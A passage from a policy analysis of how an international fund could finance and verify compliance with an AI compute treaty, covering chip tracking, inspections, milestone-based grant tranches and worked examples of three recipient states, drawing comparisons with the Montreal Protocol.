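| Money | Salaries for a licensing office | Only if officials divert it | Only payments still to come |
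| Training | Courses for customs officers or model auditors | Auditors' skills could help a developer | No |
| Monitoring equipment | Power meters and registry software | Hardly, though a government could misuse it to watch its citizens | Partly, by ending maintenance |
| Chips | A national computing centre | Yes | Only by removing them |
| Cloud computing or online access to a model | Credits for universities | Yes, but the provider can monitor use | Yes, almost at once |
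| Downloadable models | A model adapted to local languages | Yes | No |

A fund could provide money, training and monitoring equipment to meet the incremental cost of a treaty duty, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for customs training or surveys. Chips and models would mostly fall outside that cost, since a country does not need a computing centre to license imports. Scholefield and colleagues mention a cheaper way to supply expertise, through regional AI safety institutes for countries that cannot carry out audits themselves. One team of auditors could then serve many small states, though each would have to trust a body it did not control.

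Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members of the governing council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget of the treaty's bodies. Other members would not have to pay for the central staff, but such a budget does not cover a country's customs office or national register.

### AI access as a reward for joining

Many proposals treat chips and models as a reward. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things that leading countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and part of the profits. It suggests making these benefits conditional on joining safety agreements or following safety rules. It bases this on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread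 of weapons.

A reward gives donors more leverage than repaying costs does. Suppose complying costs a country 2. If a fund pays exactly 2, the country ends up at zero, the same as if it did not comply and received nothing. If complying instead brings access to AI worth 5, the country gains 3, which it would lose by leaving. Because the incremental-cost rule keeps recipients from profiting, the money gives them little reason to stay once they have found another reason to leave.

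But the reward has to be something the country could not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in January 2025, so access to ordinary chatbots would lack additionality. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make access scarce by allowing only members to own or run chips that need supervision. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, but a country whose hospitals and offices had come to depend on AI could lose much more.

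Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states in such bargains could use access to force unrelated concessions, or withdraw it after recipients had planned around it, leaving them more dependent than before. They add that sharing technology could narrow the gap between leaders and followers enough to tempt a follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. They recommend starting with safer forms of aid, such as basic digital infrastructure.

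Competition between donors could make any condition harder to enforce, because a country that lost one donor's support could turn to a rival. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI access and training in developing countries, and China promises help with infrastructure. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatories, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). A country that fails to meet the Multilateral Fund's conditions has fewer alternatives, because the fund's donors and recipients decide together in one committee.

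### The United Nations' plans for a fund

The United Nations' plan for financing AI capacity in poorer countries is not tied to a treaty. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to pay for this capacity. The resulting report of July 2025 proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1–3 billion. The fund would give the least prepared countries a minimum of skills, data, models and computing power, and move a first group up one tier within two to four years. Governments and charities would provide most of the money, and large technology companies might donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions.

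Guterres then told governments, in a speech the United Nations published, that he would soon begin consultations on setting up the fund. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, according to UN Geneva (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that capacity was also one of his four priorities at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. The fund still appears to be only a proposal, and Guterres, its main advocate, is about to step down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), describes the race to succeed him.

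One option in the UN report is conditional funding, in which the fund could release money as countries reach agreed milestones. This would follow the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The report also suggests ordinary grants based on proposals, and cancelling debts if countries invest the same amount in AI. The milestones would measure how much AI capacity a country had built, whereas a treaty's conditions would concern how well the country controlled that capacity. A government that opened a computing centre but failed to register it could meet a UN milestone while falling behind on its treaty duties.

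The two aims overlap. The report calls for countries to have regulators who understand the technology, and a treaty would need the same people. But a fund with both aims would have to decide how to treat a country that did well on one and badly on the other. The Global Environment Facility could have faced the same conflict if it had promoted Russia's chemical industry while paying to close part of it.

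### Where the ozone comparison is weak

Extra computing aid could make it easier for a country to breach an AI treaty, whereas extra aid from the Multilateral Fund seldom makes a breach easier because it usually pays for equipment that uses a substitute chemical. The UN report counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally and spent it all on chips, each would have about $33 million, enough for roughly 1,040 H100s at 2025 prices. These could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about 11 days at full speed, or four weeks at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A country could therefore reach the limit between two quarterly updates of the treaty's register.

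These figures show that an ordinary development grant could buy enough chips to break the treaty, though the chips would also need buildings, electricity and skilled staff. The UN favours a little local computing power plus cloud services for the poorest countries, rather than a purchase of this kind. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the treaty's limit low, so a run slightly above it would not be expected to produce a superintelligence.

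The danger from a given chip can also grow over time, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does much the same damage whenever someone releases it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a cluster could do what once took nine times as many chips. Their draft restricts research partly to slow this down. If the restrictions failed, members would have to register ever smaller clusters, and the cost of complying would rise after the fund had fixed its grants.

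Donors might try to keep control of the chips they give. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building a tamper-resistant processor into AI chips so that others can check or limit their use. It also warns that one bloc could exploit flaws in the licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. Donors who could restrict chips to punish a treaty breach could also do so in a trade dispute, so recipients would have good reason to refuse such controls. Donors cannot take back training at all, because engineers keep the skills they have learned.

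Delays would also matter more in an AI treaty. Eleven years passed between the first caution to North Korea and its suspension from trade in HCFCs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and therefore recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty. The 18-month extension that developing countries can give themselves under the Trade Facilitation Agreement would be long enough to build four such centres one after another. But that speed required an exceptionally capable builder. A few extra months for a country with unstable electricity would probably do little harm, unless a foreign developer used them.

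The countries best able to build dangerous systems are mostly rich. The United States and China lead, and Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as possible followers. None could easily claim to lack money, although any of them might lack a proven method of verification. A fund would have to measure need carefully. The Montreal Protocol's per-person consumption limit let Kuwait keep its Article 5 status despite its oil wealth. A similar limit on chips per person would make a rich state eligible if it was just starting to build data centres.

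The largest difference may be how much harm one violation could do. Chayes and Chayes thought treaties could work despite some breaches, as speed limits do despite some speeding, and that is reasonable when damage builds up gradually. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Suppose 150 members each have a 99% chance of complying in a given year, independently of each other. That would be an excellent record for an ozone treaty, but the chance that all 150 comply is only about 22%.

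This calculation exaggerates the danger because most breaches would be countries with few chips submitting their registers late. If only ten members could build a dangerous system, the chance that all ten comply is about 90%, which would still alarm anyone who shares the draft's premise. People who expect AI to do smaller or more gradual harm could accept more breaches, and the ozone record would be a better guide for them.

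High stakes also make some kinds of aid harder to withhold. If donors stopped paying for a country's monitoring equipment, they would know less about what it was doing just when they had most reason to worry. Donors faced a similar difficulty with Russia, whose CFC producers would have done more harm without help to close. Access to AI models is easier to withhold because the donors' safety does not depend on the recipient having it.

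### Why it may hold for most members

Most countries neither make advanced chips nor train leading models. They would join an AI treaty as importers, much as small islands belong to the Montreal Protocol as importers of refrigerants. Their main duties would be to license shipments, keep a register, answer letters and let inspectors in. The ozone record is directly relevant to these countries, and suggests that grants for collecting data work quickly, that licences have little effect unless customs officers enforce them, and that some apparent breaches will be counting errors like Zambia's.

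Chips are in some ways easier to track than gas. Many have serial numbers, an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, and the sales records of a few manufacturers could provide a second count. They are harder to track in other ways because they last for years, a smuggler can fit a valuable load into a van, and a customer on another continent can use them remotely.

Helping importers need not cost much. A fund that gave 100 countries $1 million a year each for a licensing office and a register would spend $100 million a year, less than half of what the Multilateral Fund will have in an average year from 2027 to 2029. Donors would have a selfish reason to pay, because developers who wanted to avoid the rules would look for the country with the weakest checks.

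That possibility also limits the comparison, since an importer could start hosting a large data centre much faster than a small island could start producing CFCs. Delayed effort would then do more harm. A government might have enough staff to start licensing chip imports but wait for a grant, and nobody would have recorded the chips that arrived in the meantime.

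## Tying AI capacity aid to verifiable milestones

If nobody records the AI chips that enter a country while its government waits for a grant, the fund must later work out how many there are before it can judge whether the government has declared them all. Outsiders can often find out who bought chips, and inspectors can confirm that declared chips are where they should be. Establishing what the chips are computing is much harder.

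### What outsiders can check today

| Fact | Method | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Sales and customs records | In use | Perhaps a million chips have no known owner |
| Whether declared chips are on site | Visits that compare serial numbers | Ready | Needs the host's consent, and owners can swap labels |
| Roughly where a working chip is | Timing its replies to distant servers | Prototype, with a product in development | Useless before installation, and skilled owners can distort the timing |
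| Whether a large undeclared site exists | Satellite images and electricity records | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts | Weak for smaller or hidden sites |
| What the chips are computing | Meters in the chips or devices attached to them | Years of research away | Owners could tamper with early versions |
| Any of these | Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Nearly ready | Depends on how loyal the staff are |

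The research group Epoch AI has the best public count of who owns AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest probably have ordinary owners too. But Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites.

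Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought such visits could start immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. But a firm might fool inspectors with replicas. US federal prosecutors allege in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) that smugglers sent servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. Before a government inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to transfer serial-number stickers to the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. The strongest test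 is to switch on a chip and check the cryptographic key inside it.

The same key makes remote checks possible. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws on the same earlier study but puts the total at less than $1 million over several years, so the estimates are rough. Nvidia is developing a version. Its representatives privately told a congressman that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), although the industry's association had called the proposed rules "potentially infeasible".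 *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, favours this method, with inspections to follow up leads, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would make exporters or chipmakers verify where exported chips are, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the act passes, a treaty fund might get a second set of location records without paying for it, though recipients would have to trust an American system.

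Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 has chillers like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that deliberate concealment might hide 10,000 chips or more. Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

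The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration of clusters starting at 16 H100s. For clusters between that size and roughly 10,000 H100s, a fund would depend on sales records, informants and the government's own efforts. Some clusters in this range are large enough to reach the treaty's training limit within weeks.

Hardware could eventually report what chips are doing. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. They think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with a serious effort. The estimates differ partly because their scheme installs separate devices in data centres, so it doesn't have to wait for owners to replace their chips. In *Verifying International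 Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that owners could get around both kinds of hardware until research advances.

Someone would also have to check the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Until such hardware is ready, a fund can reasonably pay for laws, staff, registers and inspections, but it would be unwise to pay a country for keeping its training runs below a limit unless inspectors are stationed at every site.

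### A ladder of five milestones

If a state hosts several data centres but has no AI regulator, a fund could pay it to meet five successive milestones. The early milestones are easier for the government to control, while the later ones are closer to the treaty's purpose.

| Milestone | What proves it | How someone could fake it | Does the government control the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law is in force | The published text and a first decision under it | Exempt state-owned sites, or leave the law unused | Mostly, though parliament may refuse |
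| A staffed office is at work | Payroll records and a practical test | List absent employees, or borrow staff for the visit | Partly, because companies can hire the staff away |
| The government declares its clusters | A register that agrees with sales, customs and electricity records | Declare only what outsiders already know about | Partly, because owners may hide chips from it |
| Inspections match the declaration | Short-notice visits to a random sample of working chips | Set up replicas, or move chips in for the visit | Partly, because owners must cooperate |
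| Nobody finds an undeclared cluster for a year | A clean result after an agreed amount of searching | Hide the cluster well, or obstruct the search | Hardly, because a foreign firm could hide one |

Passing a law is weak evidence of capacity by itself, as the Montreal Protocol's licensing systems showed. A fund could also require a first decision under the law, such as a licence for one data centre, which would at least show that officials have used it. To test the regulator's staff, inspectors could give them a mixed set of shipping documents and see whether they pick out the shipments of AI chips. This would be better evidence than a headcount, because a ministry can pad a payroll much more easily than it can coach twenty people to pass the test.

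The fund should keep its chip sales records private until the government has submitted its register of declared chips. Otherwise officials could copy the fund's list and leave out everything else. If the register matches the sales records, that shows only that the government has declared the chips the makers know they sold there, since smuggled chips would appear in neither.

Inspections work well for declared chips. If 5% of the chips are missing or fake, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors must visit at short notice, so that owners don't have time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the American bill would give them that time because it requires only "periodic" audits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound.

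A cheaper check is to ask owners to send in specific, randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald think this would cause little disruption, because one American computing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. They would have owners send the chips to an American embassy, but a treaty fund would need a more neutral location, with staff who can recognise a replica. Neither kind of inspection can find undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same difficulty for checks on how chips are used.

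A year's search that finds nothing is good evidence against a large hidden cluster but weak evidence against a small one. If there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden cluster, and the search would find a large one 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the search would find a small one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

This milestone also gives the regulator a reason not to look for hidden clusters, because finding one in the eleventh month would cost its government the money. The fund should therefore count a cluster against the government only if someone else finds it first, and should treat the regulator's own discoveries as successes.

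### An illustrative grant

The grant below, including its amounts and dates, is an invented example. The state signs on 1 January 2028 and can earn $10 million in five tranches.

| Milestone | Deadline | Tranche ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A law is in force | 31 December 2028 | 1 |
| An office with 20 trained staff is at work | 30 June 2029 | 2 |
| The government declares its clusters | 31 December 2029 | 2 |
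| Inspections match the declaration | 30 June 2030 | 2 |
| Nobody finds an undeclared cluster for a year | 30 June 2031 | 3 |

The fund also spends $3 million regardless of milestones. The government receives $1 million on signing to draft the law and start hiring, and the inspectors receive $2 million for visits and equipment. Each tranche then helps pay for the next step. Half the conditional money depends on the last two milestones, so the fund can still withhold money when the results begin to matter. China had received most of the money under its HCFC agreement by that stage.

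For each of the three middle tranches, the fund reduces the payment by twice the percentage by which a government misses its target. A government that fills 90% of the posts gets 80% of the tranche, and one that fills half or fewer gets nothing. A government that falls short has a year to catch up, after which the fund pays three quarters of any additional amount it has earned. Unearned money goes to other recipients, much as Svensson proposed.

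The fund pays the first and last tranches in full or not at all. If someone other than the government finds an undeclared cluster first, the last tranche lapses. If the government hid the cluster, the fund also reduces any later grant by the total it has paid in tranches.

### Three recipients

The first recipient is willing to comply but unable to. It passes the law on time, but data-centre companies hire away its engineers and it fills only 12 of the 20 posts by the deadline. A year later it has filled 18. Its first register covers 85% of the chips in the sales records, and it finds the rest within the year. Inspectors can match 95% of its declared chips. Then an electricity company tells the inspectors about a foreign firm's undeclared cluster that the office had missed, and the state loses the last tranche.

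The second recipient could meet every deadline but hopes for a larger grant. It also fills 12 posts, then tells the fund it cannot hire more engineers without another $5 million. The fund refuses. Within three months the state has filled every post, and it meets all the later milestones.

The third recipient has an efficient administration, and its law, office, register and inspections are all in order. It declares 20,000 chips but hides 2,000 H100s that it bought from smugglers. The hidden cluster uses about two megawatts, well below what satellites reliably detect.

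| Tranche | Maximum | Unable | Waiting | Concealing, if nobody finds the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Office: on time | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Office: after catching up | – | 0.9 | 1.2 | – |
| Declaration: on time | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Declaration: after catching up | – | 0.45 | – | – |
| Inspection | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clean year | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
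| Total ($ million) | 10.0 | 5.95 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

The schedule fails badly here because it pays the most to the state that deceives the fund and the least to the one that tries hardest. The second milestone also does not distinguish the unable state from the waiting one, since each fills 12 posts and receives $400,000.

When a state is delaying in order to get more money, the fund usually finds out only after it refuses to pay more and the state finishes quickly. The fund could learn this sooner by offering help in kind, such as a regional team that runs the state's regulator for two years. A state that really cannot hire engineers has good reason to accept, whereas one holding out for cash gains little from the offer. The test is imperfect, because an honest government may also refuse if it doesn't want foreigners running its regulator.

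Waiting cost the second state only $400,000, so it was worthwhile if the state saw more than an 8% chance of getting the extra $5 million. Abolishing the catch-up payments would raise that threshold to 32%, but it would also cut the unable state's total from $5.95 million to $4.6 million. A better option would be to keep the catch-up payments and make the refusal to pay the extra money believable, for example by fixing the maximum grant in the treaty.

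The unable state's biggest loss was largely bad luck, since it would have earned another $3 million if the electricity company had called the office first. The fund could pay half the last tranche for carrying out an agreed search and half for a clean result, which would raise the state's total to $7.45 million. The concealing state would still collect the full amount, because it could search everywhere except the building it already knew about.

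No adjustment to the tranches would deter the concealing state. At 2025 prices, 2,000 H100s cost about $62 million. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding them in time to stop the last tranche of $10 million, the state would expect to lose $2 million. Even if detection were certain, it would lose only about a sixth of what it paid for the chips. The fund might also struggle to prove that the government knew about the cluster. Catching such a state depends on whistleblowers, intelligence and control of the chip trade, and deterring it requires penalties much larger than a capacity grant.

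### Who should qualify

An AI fund could set a cut-off date like the Multilateral Fund's. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners who expect a fund to pay for the fitting have less reason to wait for chips with the device built in. Governments would need to set the date before negotiations begin, because developers can build a data centre faster than governments can negotiate most treaties.

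But before negotiations, nobody has the authority to set a date. A few donors could announce one, though other governments might reasonably refuse to be bound by it. An early date would also hurt countries that build their first data centres later. It would soon exclude nearly all the hardware in use, because owners replace chips much sooner than factories replace production lines.

The cutoff date should therefore apply only to compensation for changing chips. The fund should still pay to register and inspect new clusters, since those are the ones other countries most want to know about. The cutoff should be based on when a chip was manufactured, which the maker can confirm, because an owner could easily lie about when it installed the chip.

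Paying states that have already complied removes a reason to delay compliance, as in the earlier example of the capable state. Early compliance matters more for AI because an early register records chips before owners resell them. The drawback is cost. If 60 states qualify for the $10 million grant and 20 of them already have working regulators, those 20, some of which would be wealthy, could collect $200 million, much of it for things they would have done anyway.

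As a compromise, the fund could let every state start on the step it has reached, but pay for steps already taken only if the state is poor. Rich states would still have an incentive to delay, so the fund should not pay them for late steps either. The income test would have to use figures that governments cannot easily adjust, since population statistics can be disputed, as they are in Lebanon.

### Money the fund should not withhold

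The $1 million paid on signing is a guaranteed minimum. A ministry with no lawyers or engineers cannot get a law passed to earn the money it needs to hire them, so without this payment the least capable states might never start. Critics can object that waiting and concealing states receive it too. It may also replace money the government would have spent itself, as happened with the World Bank's support for Russia's project office.

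These objections are good reasons to keep the floor small and to provide part of it in kind, because a government that doesn't intend to pass a law has less use for a legal drafter on loan than for cash. They don't justify abolishing the floor, which is less than 8% of the $13 million package and makes the other conditions much fairer.

The case for protecting the monitoring money is stronger, because a fund that stopped paying for inspections would lose information about the states it trusts least. A protected budget could also pay for rewards to whistleblowers, who may offer the best chance of finding a small hidden computing cluster.

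A government could obstruct inspectors while still receiving the money. Paying the inspectors directly largely prevents this, and the fund can still withhold the next tranche if they cannot get in. A more serious worry, which Baker and colleagues warn about, is that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power, so the fund should protect the monitoring budget without giving inspectors unlimited access.

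### Access or hardware

Donors may also offer computing power as a reward for reaching the later milestones. A major advantage of online access is that the provider can end it. Ansari writes that suspending a cloud customer's account is already feasible and widely done, whereas switching off chips remotely needs more research and may be politically unacceptable.

Recipients may also object to relying on foreign cloud access. Once hospitals and schools depend on it, donors might find it too cruel to withdraw, which would make the threat of withdrawal much weaker. A fund could reduce this problem by suspending only large training jobs and leaving everyday services running, but a state could still turn to a rival provider.

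A middle course is to give countries hardware that can run existing models but is poorly suited to training new ones. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow connections to everything else. Such a group could send text to users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and physical monitoring. Better training methods may weaken the restriction. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

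Cloud access looks like the safer reward for a state that has only just set up a regulator. Restricted hardware would make more sense after a few years of matching inspections, or where poor connections make cloud services unreliable.

### Who releases the money

Donors who decide on each tranche can punish a recipient over an unrelated quarrel or excuse an ally's failures. A separate body with fixed instructions would reduce both risks, as Buchanan and Svensson hoped. It could also make recipients more willing to admit inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that adversaries in arms control agreements relied disproportionately on inspections by international institutions. CSET likewise recommends that a trusted third party run the servers that check chip locations, to avoid conflicts of interest.

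Inspecting only large sites would not require an enormous organisation. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at about 1,300 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so inspecting them at the same rate would take roughly 800 to 3,100 visits a year. Covering the 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts would take 23,000 to 69,000 visits a year, although many of those sites have no AI chips and one visit might be enough to exclude them.

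Independence has drawbacks. Donors may contribute less to a fund whose decisions they do not control, and a body made up of recipients might be lenient because its members expect to be judged next. It would also take years to build. Chennery and colleagues suggest starting with bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

Much of the evidence about hidden clusters would come from national intelligence agencies, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such evidence hard to verify. A donor might know that a state was hiding chips but refuse to tell the body how it knew. If the body stopped a tranche on the donor's word alone, donors would regain control of the decision, but if it ignored the tip, it might keep paying a state that was building something dangerous.

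The fund could let any member's tip trigger a short-notice inspection, but stop payments only because of what the inspectors find or because the recipient refuses to admit them. The donor can then keep its source secret, and the recipient keeps its funding if the tip was wrong. Donors could still abuse the procedure by sending inspectors to one innocent site after another, so the fund should limit how many inspections each member can request a year.
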